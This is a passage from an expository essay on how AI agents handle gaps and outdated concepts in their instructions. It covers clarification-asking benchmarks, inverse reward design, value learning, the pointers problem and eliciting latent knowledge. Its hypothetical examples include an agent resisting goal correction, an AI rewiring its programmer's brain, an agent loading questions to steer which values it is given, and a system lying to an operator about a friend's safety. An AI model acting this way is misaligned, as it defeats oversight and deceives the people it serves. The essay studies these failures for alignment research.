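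A rate of 52% isn't obviously too high or too low, because some of the gaps are harmless. Pu and colleagues built 85 versions from the benchmark behind these sessions. The agents reliably guessed the missing detail in 15 of them but could not complete 40 without it, so a rate of zero is certainly too low.

The October 2026 study *AM-Bench* included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they also seldom asked questions. It ran each of five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and carries out its actions. In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs, but in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. Since the models were the same in all four, a low rate doesn't show that a model failed to notice the gap. Some may have noticed it and carried on because of how the harness was set up.

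The agents in this study got no replies to their questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness given complete instructions. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

| What the instructions lacked | Successful runs | Estimate with answers |
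|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers to the agents' questions would have nearly tripled the success rate when the goal was missing, but they would have made almost no difference when a constraint was missing, because the agents hardly ever asked. Agents succeeded in about three quarters of the runs with complete instructions, so the gain of 3.2 points for missing constraints implies that they asked in roughly one run in 25. One likely reason is that agents can carry on working without the constraint. In one task, for example, the researchers removed a ban on using certain private information.

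An ambiguous goal also did better than a missing one before the estimated answers, but worse after them. Pu and colleagues noticed something similar when they replaced details with vague phrases instead of deleting them. Phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to see. None of these experiments involved a change of ontology. But a goal that has splintered still has all its words, and "carbon" or "the right end" looks as complete to an agent as before, so agents may be especially unlikely to ask about such goals.

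## Treating the specification as evidence of the programmer's goal

An agent that overlooks a gap in its instructions is treating the words as the definition of its goal. A definition can't leave anything out, so the agent has no reason to look for what is missing. The agent could instead treat the words as evidence of the programmer's goal. That goal led the programmer to write them, so the agent can reason back from the words to the goal. For example, the programmer might have written "Hold the office at 21 °C" to keep people comfortable or to protect a piano.

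### Goals that can be mistaken

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, designed an agent whose top-level goals are hypotheses about something outside the agent, so they can be wrong or incomplete. He calls this "external reference semantics". Goals that are correct by definition would give an agent a motive to resist correction. Suppose an agent has three such goals and the programmer wants to delete one. Its future self will pursue all three if it prevents the change but only two if it allows the change, so it prevents the change. An agent that regards the third goal as a guess about what the programmer meant has no such motive, because protecting a wrong guess doesn't help it achieve what the programmer meant.

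Four imagined conversations show how much can still go wrong. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI ignores the programmer's protests because revising its goals would not produce more copies. The programmer then adds a higher goal, that the programmer should be satisfied with the AI's goals, and the second AI sets out to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize satisfaction. The third AI understands that its goals should come from what the programmer wants when sane. It agrees to revise them, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth AI asks the programmer before acting, because it remembers that it has misread goals before and that a ten-second delay does little harm.

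The third AI uses "causal validity semantics". The agent examines the chain of causes that produced its goals. An intention led to a plan for the AI, the plan led to keystrokes, and the keystrokes became code. Anything that enters the chain from outside is an "extraneous cause", and the agent should undo its effects. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI that is typing the word "friendly" when a stray "q" appears after the first two letters. The AI deletes the "q" rather than deciding that it should write "frqendly". Typing errors and bugs in the AI's own code are also extraneous causes, as is a design that fails to do what the programmer pictured.

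The same reasoning can repair a goal that rests on a false belief. The order to eliminate witches came from a wish to reduce disease and the belief that witches cause it. The agent keeps the wish, corrects the belief and derives a new goal from the two. Programmers who can't fully explain why they want something can mark it as an "anchor". If their stated reason turns out to be bad, the agent looks for other reasons they may have had, instead of simply dropping the goal.

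Causal history doesn't tell the agent where to stop, however, so someone has to decide that the programmer's motivation is the right place. The design relies on the rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes", but the programmer's intentions have causes too, including natural selection. An agent that kept tracing causes back past the wish for comfortable colleagues would arrive at reproduction, or at no goal at all. Yudkowsky saw that applying the rule to everything eliminates every goal, including any reason to apply the rule, and admitted to being "still slightly shaky on this part".

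*Re* (2002), a mailing-list reply by Yudkowsky, went further and tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable". It contains another imagined conversation, in which a programmer teaches an AI that horrified programmers usually mean a design error. The AI replies that the earlier AIs' mistakes followed from the foundations of their reasoning, so its own foundations might override the lesson in the same way. This is a good objection to any plan to teach an agent to doubt its goals after settling how it reasons about them.

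### A pool of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea a mathematical form. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Dewey's agent is comparable to AIXI, but it has a pool of possible utility functions in place of a reward signal. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories of actions and observations that could follow. The agent judges each history by every utility function in the pool, and weights each function by how probable that history makes it. The formula accepts any pool and any probabilities, so a designer still has to decide what counts as evidence for which goal.

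A bad choice can make the whole approach fail. In 2001, Yudkowsky warned that an agent with adjustable weights on its goals may really be pursuing whatever events adjust the weights: "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals. It can score 10 on the easy one or 4 on the hard one, but scores nothing if it pursues the wrong one. If it asks the programmer an honest question, it expects a score of 7. It could also word the question so that the programmer always names the easy goal.

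If the answer settles $P(U \mid h)$, however the agent obtained it, the loaded question is worth 10 and the agent will ask it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) calls this kind of learning "value selection", because the agent selects the values it will come to have. To avoid this, the specification has to be evidence about something the agent cannot change. If $P(U \mid h)$ describes a fact about the programmer that was already true before the question, the loaded answer carries no information. Pursuing the easy goal would then have a 50% chance of being wrong and be worth only 5, so the agent prefers the honest question.

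### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calculates such probabilities for reward functions, one kind of specification. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well for terrain with lawns and dirt paths, but the robot then comes across lava, which she hadn't considered.

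The reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$ of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Alice's true weights are $w^*$. She writes the weights $\tilde w$, the proxy reward, for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows the proxy. The central assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

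$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. At zero she picks proxies at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any candidate $w$ is what she really wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

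The numerator is large if the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced scores highly under $w$. The denominator $Z(w)$ adds up the same expression for every proxy she could have written, so a candidate gains no advantage if it rates every behaviour highly. Alice's numbers affect the result only through $\tilde\phi$, the behaviour they produced in training, so the robot learns the same thing from any two proxies that lead to the same behaviour there.

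Suppose the robot thinks the true weight for crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and it can avoid the lava by taking a detour that lowers its reward by 2. No route in the training environment touches lava, so the three candidates have the same numerator and the same $Z$. After seeing Alice's proxy, the robot therefore still assigns each candidate a probability of one third, even if she wrote a weight of 0 for lava.

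| True weight for lava | Probability | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | −10 | −2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −2 |
| +10 | 1/3 | +10 | −2 |
| Average | | 0 | −2 |
| Worst case | | −10 | −2 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights. Here the average weight on lava is 0, the same weight a robot would use if it took the proxy literally. The robot therefore behaves the same way even though it has correctly inferred that Alice's view of lava is unknown. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, −10 for crossing the lava and −2 for the detour, and takes the detour.

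The risk-averse robot would also walk around a pot of gold if gold, like lava, had been missing from the training environment. Asking Alice is worth up to about 2.7 here by the earlier measure of a question's value, because a robot that knew the answer would average $(−2 + 0 + 10)/3$. The robot could also start with better probabilities. If it gave −10 a probability of one half and the other two values a quarter each, crossing would average −2.5, and even a robot that maximised expected reward would take the detour. But to choose those probabilities, it would have to know something about people and lava that isn't in the specification.

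Planning for the worst case also requires the designer to choose a reference point, because rewards are relative. Suppose the robot measures every option against crossing the lava. Crossing then scores 0 under all three weights, while the detour scores 8, −2 or −12. The detour has the lower worst case, so the risk-averse robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results from the average features of the training environment. They suspect this was because the test environments resembled the training environment, so another reference point might work better elsewhere.

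They also needed a way to compute $Z(w)$, since every possible proxy poses a planning problem of its own. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies and adds the candidate $w$ to it. The other adds up over all possible routes instead of all proxies:

$$Z(w) \approx \left(\int \exp\!\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

In this version, the robot behaves as if Alice had demonstrated the training behaviour $\beta$ times and it were inferring her goal from those demonstrations, a task called inverse reinforcement learning.

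In the experiments, a simulated robot trained on maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava. With inverse reward design it avoided the lava, which a robot that took its specified reward literally might cross. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. In some cells of the test maps, one sensor indicated the target and the other indicated grass, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors indicated.

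The hardest versions described each cell with 50 raw measurements and had no lava feature. The proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers fitted it to 1,000 sampled examples of those three terrains. The robot still avoided the lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual measurements explained the proxy equally well. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava cells "target".

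These results show that the method can work when the designer behaves as the model assumes. However, Alice was a simulation, and the robot that did better used both the inference and the worst-case planning, which the lava example suggests it needed.

Inverse reward design would not be enough for the robot in the corridor. Its programmer wrote "right end" for a corridor with four places, where "three steps from the left wall" leads to the same behaviour. Inverse reward design would therefore treat the door and the socket as equally likely goals, whereas de Blanc's translation ruled out the socket because of what the robot could see. In the new corridor, each of the two places is worth 1 under one reading and 0 under the other, so their worst cases are equal and caution doesn't help the robot choose.

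### What the author left out

Inverse reward design treats Alice's silence about lava as uninformative, though people often treat silence as evidence. In *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, an interview with the researcher Long Ouyang, Davey (2017) describes a test in which someone sees the strings A, AAA and AAAAA and has to guess the rule. People quickly see that the number of As must be odd. A literal program might infer only that every string must contain an A, which also fits the examples.

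People who see the examples A, AAA and AAAAA notice that AA and AAAA are missing. Suppose that strings have at most six letters and the rule is either "any number of As" or "an odd number of As". If the examples were arbitrary strings that somebody had labelled as correct, both rules would fit and the learner should stay undecided. But if the author picked three different examples at random from the strings that obey the rule, these three are 20 times as likely under the odd rule, because it allows only one set of three strings and the other rule allows 20. The evidence is stronger still if the author is trying to help, because someone teaching "any number" would make sure to include a string with an even number of As.

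Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, tested whether a program could use this kind of reasoning. They asked people to teach four rules about strings, such as "the string is in square brackets", by giving examples. The 39 teachers in the analysis often gave pairs that differed only in the feature the rule depended on, such as "[dog]" as correct and "dog" as incorrect. One program treated the examples as arbitrary, and another modelled which examples a helpful teacher would give for each rule. The second program did better in most settings and never did noticeably worse. In one setting it raised accuracy from 0.25 to 0.8. But it had to choose among only three candidate rules each time, and its model of a helpful teacher was based on examples that real teachers had given.

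Assuming that a person is trying to teach is risky when they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches a person walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A "literal" person, who just wants to get somewhere, walks on the grass half the time if it is allowed. A "pedagogic" person always walks on it if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose the person walks on the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero. If the person was literal, the second robot has used very weak evidence to become certain that grass is forbidden.

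Milli and Dragan proved that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be the literal and pedagogic person, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the robots that expect them. Both robots infer goals, so neither is literal in the sense of obeying words as written. If $U$ is the payoff they share,

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The three inequalities hold because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher therefore never does better than one that fails to recognise a teacher.

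They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them knowing that a learner would study their route. The robot had to work out which of three colours were dangerous. The robot that expected a literal person did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those just acting, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those teaching. In simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teachers still did better, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

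A more accurate model of people can be worse at inferring their goals, as Milli and Dragan show with a small artificial example. One model of behaviour makes the observed actions four times as probable as another model does, yet it gives the true goals a lower probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The second figure corrects a slip in the paper's arithmetic.) The example depends on a bad prior, which treats two goals as equally common when one occurs twice as often in the data. With the right prior, the more accurate model would do better. An agent that has to guess a programmer's motivation could still face this problem, since it may misjudge how common each motivation is.

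An omission is evidence only if the author had the case in mind. Suppose that Alice's training environment did contain lava, and that she had only two proxies to choose from, one that sent the robot across it and one that sent it around. She chose the first. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who hated lava would do this about once in 3,000 times. The probability that lava is worth −10 falls from one third to about 1 in 5,600, so the robot should cross. Alice's specification is the same as before, and only the environment in which she wrote it has changed. An agent that receives the specification without a record of that environment can't tell the two situations apart.

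### Authors with false beliefs about the agent

A programmer can also be wrong about what the agent will do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) represents what a user wants as expectations about how often the agent visits certain states, such as "reaches the exit" or "never enters the puddle". The user writes a reward function that would produce this behaviour if the user's beliefs about the agent and its environment were correct. The reward is misspecified if the agent can maximise it in the real environment and still violate an expectation.

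Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that sometimes no single reward function works in both the user's model and the robot's, so a search for the "true" reward, as in inverse reward design, must fail. In this example, the conclusion holds only because the supervisor has to reward the means, pressing a switch, instead of the goal, reaching the safe state. Rewards attach to actions, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same function would work however the switches were wired.

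The method assumes that the agent knows the user's model. It treats states that every optimal plan in that model visits as possible goals, and states that no optimal plan visits as possible prohibitions. It then looks for a plan that respects all of these in the real environment, and asks the user only about the ones that prevent such a plan. On five kinds of grid world, it asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions and took less than four minutes. A version of inverse reward design violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. But that version left out the step that computes probabilities and couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows that asking questions helps.

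*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to goals that users never state because they think them inevitable. A tourist asks for a route to the art museum and expects to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, so sees no need to mention either. For each model of the city that the tourist might have, the agent finds the places that every route to the museum passes through. These "bottlenecks" are its candidates for unstated goals.

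The agent next checks which combinations of bottlenecks it can include in a route. If it can include them all, it does so without asking. Otherwise it chooses the question with the lowest expected total cost, counting any further questions that each answer would make necessary. This explains the office example well, since the programmer may have specified only the temperature because they assumed that people in a room at 21 °C would be comfortable. But most bottlenecks exist only because of geography. A tourist in a hurry who would have gladly taken the metro is sent on a walk across the river, because the agent could include the walk and so didn't ask.

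### Goals and mistakes

All these methods assume something about how well the programmer pursues the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent can't learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$, which is what the person does in each situation. For every $R$ there is some $p$ that produces exactly this policy, so observing the policy can't rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows the whole policy.

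Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. That fails here because some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves like this.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do in every situation, and fails perfectly.

Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that describes something. Anyone who has the policy can construct these explanations from it with a short program. Anyone who has the reasonable explanation $(\dot p, \dot R)$ can compute the policy by applying $\dot p$ to $\dot R$. For each absurd explanation, therefore,

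$$K(\text{absurd}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(\dot p, \dot R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants in any reasonable programming language. The reasonable explanation has to describe a person's real values and biases separately, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex than the absurd ones. There is also a version of it with the opposite reward and a reversed planner, and this is about equally complex.

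Inverse reward design has this ambiguity in its main formula. The likelihood depends on the product $\beta w$, so it stays the same if both change sign. Any reward function Alice writes is therefore equally likely whether she hates lava and designs well or loves lava and reliably designs the opposite of what she wants. The robot infers the first only because its designers required $\beta$ to be positive.

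The result can look purely theoretical because, as *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges, people usually find it obvious what other people want. For example, someone who sees a colleague set the heating to 21 °C will assume that the colleague wants the office warm. One natural reply to the theorem is to assume that people's values are fairly simple and that people are fairly good at pursuing them. But this adds an assumption about the planner, so it accepts the theorem's conclusion that behaviour isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions".

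The assumptions may be easy to state. According to *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a simple one can pick out even a very complex reward function. *Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes taking the assumptions from people, who already use similar ones to interpret one another. *Three anchorings* adds that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and suggests using people's mental models of themselves and others. These models contain information that behaviour doesn't, because two people could act identically and have different models. This is a promising reply for ordinary cases. A programmer's colleagues would agree that the movers should not overheat, but might well disagree about which kind of time a "year of happiness" refers to.

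*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests using a person's other values as evidence too. Human values have a rational structure in which some values give rise to others, so an agent can infer one value from another as well as from behaviour. A list of weights doesn't show this structure. If Alice penalised deep water because it would destroy the robot, she presumably wants to keep the robot intact and would penalise lava too. An agent using inverse reward design can't infer this when it starts with independent weights for water and lava.

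Language models can make these inferences without an explicit formula, presumably because their training text includes many people explaining what they want and why. A model trained on text about lava doesn't start by treating −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely. This may be how the agents tested by Pu and colleagues reliably guessed some of the missing task details. But a correct guess may show only that the model has learned what most users want. Most people who heat an office want comfort, so "comfort" is a good guess even for a model that has no information about this programmer. A better test would keep the instruction the same and change the facts about its author, for example by mentioning a piano.

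### Goals outside the hypothesis space

Bayesian inference can only redistribute probability among the goals the agent considers. If the true goal starts with a probability of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the programmer writes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method needs a prior that includes the true reward or something reasonably close to it. Their example is a robot that sees terrain only as colours and whose hypotheses probably don't include anything like the true reward.

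The failure can be hard to notice because the robot's hypotheses about the reward may all agree. Suppose the target is red, dirt is yellow and lava is orange, exactly halfway between them, and every reward the robot considers is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue. Any such reward that gives the target 1 and dirt 0.1 must give lava the average, 0.55, so the robot has no uncertainty about lava. Even a risk-averse robot will walk into lava rather than dirt, because every reward it considers rates lava higher. If it asks only about points on which its hypotheses disagree, it won't ask about lava.

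A missing name for a feature matters less than missing information. The simulated robot had no lava feature, but it could avoid lava when the raw measurements showed that the terrain was unusual. The diamond-maker that adds up a score for each atom is worse off, since even a complete list of the isotopes in a crystal wouldn't let it represent what the electronics firm wants. Expectation alignment and the search for implicit goals are similarly limited, because both assume that the user and the agent share the same set of states, or at least that every state in the agent's model corresponds to one in the user's. After a change of ontology, finding that correspondence is part of the problem.

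The programmer's behaviour may reveal that the agent's hypotheses leave something out. Suppose that all of a heating agent's hypotheses concern the motion of atoms, and that the programmer turns the heating down whenever the movers arrive. Under every hypothesis, this looks like a mistake. The agent could conclude that its hypotheses are incomplete, but it could also explain the data by concluding that the programmer is careless, which in inverse reward design means a lower $\beta$. It would then pay less attention to everything the programmer does afterwards, including attempts to correct the agent.

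## When the motivation is itself stated in outdated concepts

A heating agent with richer hypotheses could discover that its programmer wants people to be comfortable. But "people" and "comfortable" are concepts from the programmer's model of the world, which may also be wrong or too coarse.

Suppose a medieval physician builds a machine to bleed patients who have a fever. The machine correctly infers the physician's motivation, which is to restore the balance of the four humours, the fluids that physicians of the time thought determined health. But one of these fluids, black bile, doesn't exist. The machine can then ask why the physician wanted the humours in balance, and the answer, that patients should get well, still makes sense. This works only because the physician had a further reason whose terms survived the change in medicine. People also want some things for their own sake, and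 if the terms they use for those are outdated, there is no further reason to fall back on.

### Goals about things that nobody observes

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats a person as an agent whose model of the world consists mostly of latent variables. Eyes and ears supply only light and sound, and the person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from them. If $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's model, the person chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

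$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(X) \mid a\,]$$

This expectation is only the person's estimate of $U(X)$, and the person wants $U(X)$ itself to be high. People want their friends to be happy, and falsely believing that their friends are happy doesn't give them what they want. But the variables in $X$ are part of the person's model and may not match anything in the world. Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the variables a person cares about, and to say what "corresponds" means.

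The same setup shows why an agent can't learn everything from people's choices, even if people never make mistakes. Suppose $U$ is a sum $u_1(X_1) + \dots + u_n(X_n)$, and a choice affects only $X_1$. The other terms are the same for every option, so the person can ignore them when choosing, and an observer learns nothing about them from the choice. Most people care about the happiness of strangers whom their actions will never affect, but an observer couldn't learn how much they care from any record of their choices.

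Soares gives an example in which the difference between $U$ and its estimate matters a great deal. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator trusts it. Suppose the friend's safety is worth 100 to the operator, the extra resources are worth 5, and the report leaves the operator 99% sure that the friend is safe.

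| What the system does | Operator's estimate | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the friend to safety | 99 | 100 |
| Abandons the friend | 104 | 5 |

A system that maximises the operator's estimate abandons the friend, and the operator will approve of the result. Having the operator approve actions in advance, instead of judging results, wouldn't reliably prevent this kind of failure. As Wentworth points out, people can't foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and some actions may not fit their picture of the world at all. A premodern farmer, for example, could hardly give a useful opinion on a plan for genetic engineering.

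In the friend's case, the remedy is at least clear in principle. The system should look past the operator's belief to the fact it is about. This remedy doesn't work for a belief about ghosts, because there is no such fact.

### Whose model should the agent use?

An agent that plans with a person's model will repeat that person's mistakes. If it plans with a better model, the variables the person cares about may be missing. Wentworth sees this as a problem of translating between the two models. Demski (2021), in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, finds that view not quite right and uses the example of depression to explain why.

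People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition behind a person's symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Imagine people who want to eliminate depression but can't understand this more detailed account, and an AI whose model contains all the separate problems but no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't just convince people that depression is gone. Nor should it go back to their cruder model, because its treatments would then work less well. Translating their goal into the AI's model might work, but there may be no good translation, and Demski would rather the AI recognised this than used the least bad one.

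Demski's alternative starts from the point of view of the people who want help. They can't check the AI's model, but they can form an opinion of its judgement, just as someone might trust an eminent psychiatrist to tell how depressed they are better than they can themselves. The AI should therefore use models that people believe track what they care about, which here means believing that its estimate rises and falls with the true level of depression. If designers asked only for agreement with people's own estimates, the AI could achieve it by fooling them. And since depression may not exist as a single hidden variable, people have to decide for themselves what would count as a more accurate estimate.

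Demski also argued, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that the AI should learn people's starting beliefs as well as their values. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, someone who doubts this has good reason to distrust its plans, even if it has learned that person's utility function perfectly. An AI that reasoned from the person's starting beliefs would accept a surprising theory only if the person would accept it on the same evidence. It could still outperform the person, because it would have more evidence and computing power. Since human beliefs are often terrible, Demski proposed that the AI use the starting beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than those it could extract from their behaviour.

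Wentworth replied that a general method for matching models probably exists, as long as it is allowed to report sometimes that it found no match. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle those failures. The example of the corridor with the door and the socket suggests that Demski is right about those failures. Suppose two health ministers hold the same beliefs about depression and both want to eliminate it, but one cares about how patients feel and the other about whether they can work. Once the AI's model separates mood from energy, the ministers will want different treatments. As with the two programmers, a matching procedure can't tell the ministers apart, though it may be able to detect that "depression" has no exact match.

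### Getting an AI to report what it knows

To trust an AI's estimates more than their own, people need a way to get honest estimates from it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes a camera recording and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. The system can therefore choose a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way have taken the picture into account.

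A designer could add a "reporter", which answers questions by drawing on the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer honestly in harder ones. But two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and reports what is there. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

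| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photo over the lens | A crooked photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture in front of the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

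Only the last row distinguishes the two reporters, and people can't use it for training because they would label it "yes", which would reward the simulator. The simulator may also be easier to learn. It needs a model of how people interpret videos, while the translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones, which could get harder as the predictor's model grows larger and less like ours. A preference for simple reporters could then favour the simulator.

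More cameras would help for a time, but the system would still be searching for plans that look good on all of them. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case. They describe both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by arrows that show how they depend on each other. They admit that real AI models are messier, but argue that a method that fails in this simple case is not good enough.

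"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on questions with clear answers, such as whether the camera shows what is really in the room. Whether Soares's hidden friend is safe also has a clear answer. Whether ghosts are happy does not, so a direct translator would have nothing to translate.

### Can a machine extend human concepts by itself?

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of connecting an AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification". A response to their report argued that automating it completely might be impossible. Suppose a training procedure comes with two guarantees. If its examples are correct, the reporter it produces never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that the examples don't cover. People could add that case to the examples and train a new reporter. The examples would still be correct, so both guarantees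 would apply again, and the set of settled cases would keep growing:

$$E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \cdots$$

The process would end only when the reporter answered "yes" in every case where that was correct. A small set of factual examples would then settle even cases that depend on people's values, although nobody had given the procedure any information about values.

In one example, a robot surgeon finds a plan that would turn a pet dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because no food on Earth could sustain it. An owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules might ask only whether the dog would be healthy. But if the SmartVault turned its diamond into a mirror image, everyone would agree that the diamond was still there. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless too, so the reporter's answers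 must reflect which changes matter for which things, and that depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds.

The argument isn't a proof of impossibility, and critics questioned its assumptions. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the system could choose plans for which the answer was clearly "yes". If the system can leave a diamond alone, nobody has to decide whether it would still be the same diamond after being taken apart and reassembled. The set of settled cases might also stop growing long before it included every case. For example, a procedure could safely add whatever followed logically from its examples and then stop.

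These replies work well when the system has a clear case to fall back on, as in the vault example. They help less in the dog example, because a reporter has to recognise that "healthy" has become ambiguous before it can say so. For some questions, there is also no clear case to fall back on, because the things they are about already exist.

### Preferences that don't exist yet

For example, someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily divide the world into persons and things. Chimpanzees are harder to classify because they can plan and show empathy but don't use language as humans do and have a smaller frontal cortex. Knowing all of this still leaves open whether to treat them as persons. An agent deciding which isotopes count as carbon can check what the diamonds are for, but people care about persons for their own sake, so there may be no further purpose to check.

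Alice already had a preference about lava, though her specification didn't mention it. If asked, she would have said at once that she wanted the robot to avoid lava, and she would have said the same a week later. Someone who has never thought about chimpanzees, by contrast, may have no preference to report. Their answer may depend on whether the questioner first mentions chimpanzees' empathy or lack of language, and the person may then adopt whichever view they happen to express.

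An agent that learns goals by assigning probabilities to them might give a probability of one half to "chimpanzees count as persons for this programmer". That number should describe uncertainty about a fact, but when the preference is undefined, there is no such fact. The safeguard against loaded questions also fails, because it relied on the programmer's goal being fixed before the agent asked. An agent could look for signs of this problem by asking the same thing in different words and on different days. If the answers changed with the wording, that would suggest the questions were creating the preference rather than revealing one that already existed.

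De Blanc hoped that designers could learn from how people adapt their own values to a new picture of the world. According to Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), people mostly avoid doing this. They would have to base their model of the world on physics and translate their utility functions to match. Instead, they keep their old model and values, and add rules for using physics in limited circumstances. This lets them benefit from new physics without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain or as themselves. One reader objected that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it difficult to eat them. That fits Dai's description, since people can eat an apple without defining it in terms of atoms. But if a machine could copy minds, a selfish person would have to decide whether to care about the copies.

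LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the loss of faith in God as a clear human example. A reader of Dai's post described an extreme version, in which someone cares first about not displeasing God and uses all other values only to break ties. Almost every choice slightly changes the chance of displeasing God, so the other values hardly ever matter. If God disappears from the person's picture of the world, every choice suddenly depends on them. Dai doubted that anybody has such preferences, and noted that a person who did would carry on as before, because a Bayesian can't reduce the probability of God's existence to zero. The person would keep acting on whatever tiny probability was left, much like the diamond-maker that pursues fundamental carbon. In Dai's view, people who say they simply obey God also have ordinary values they can fall back on. But no such fallback exists for someone who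 isn't sure what pain or the self is.

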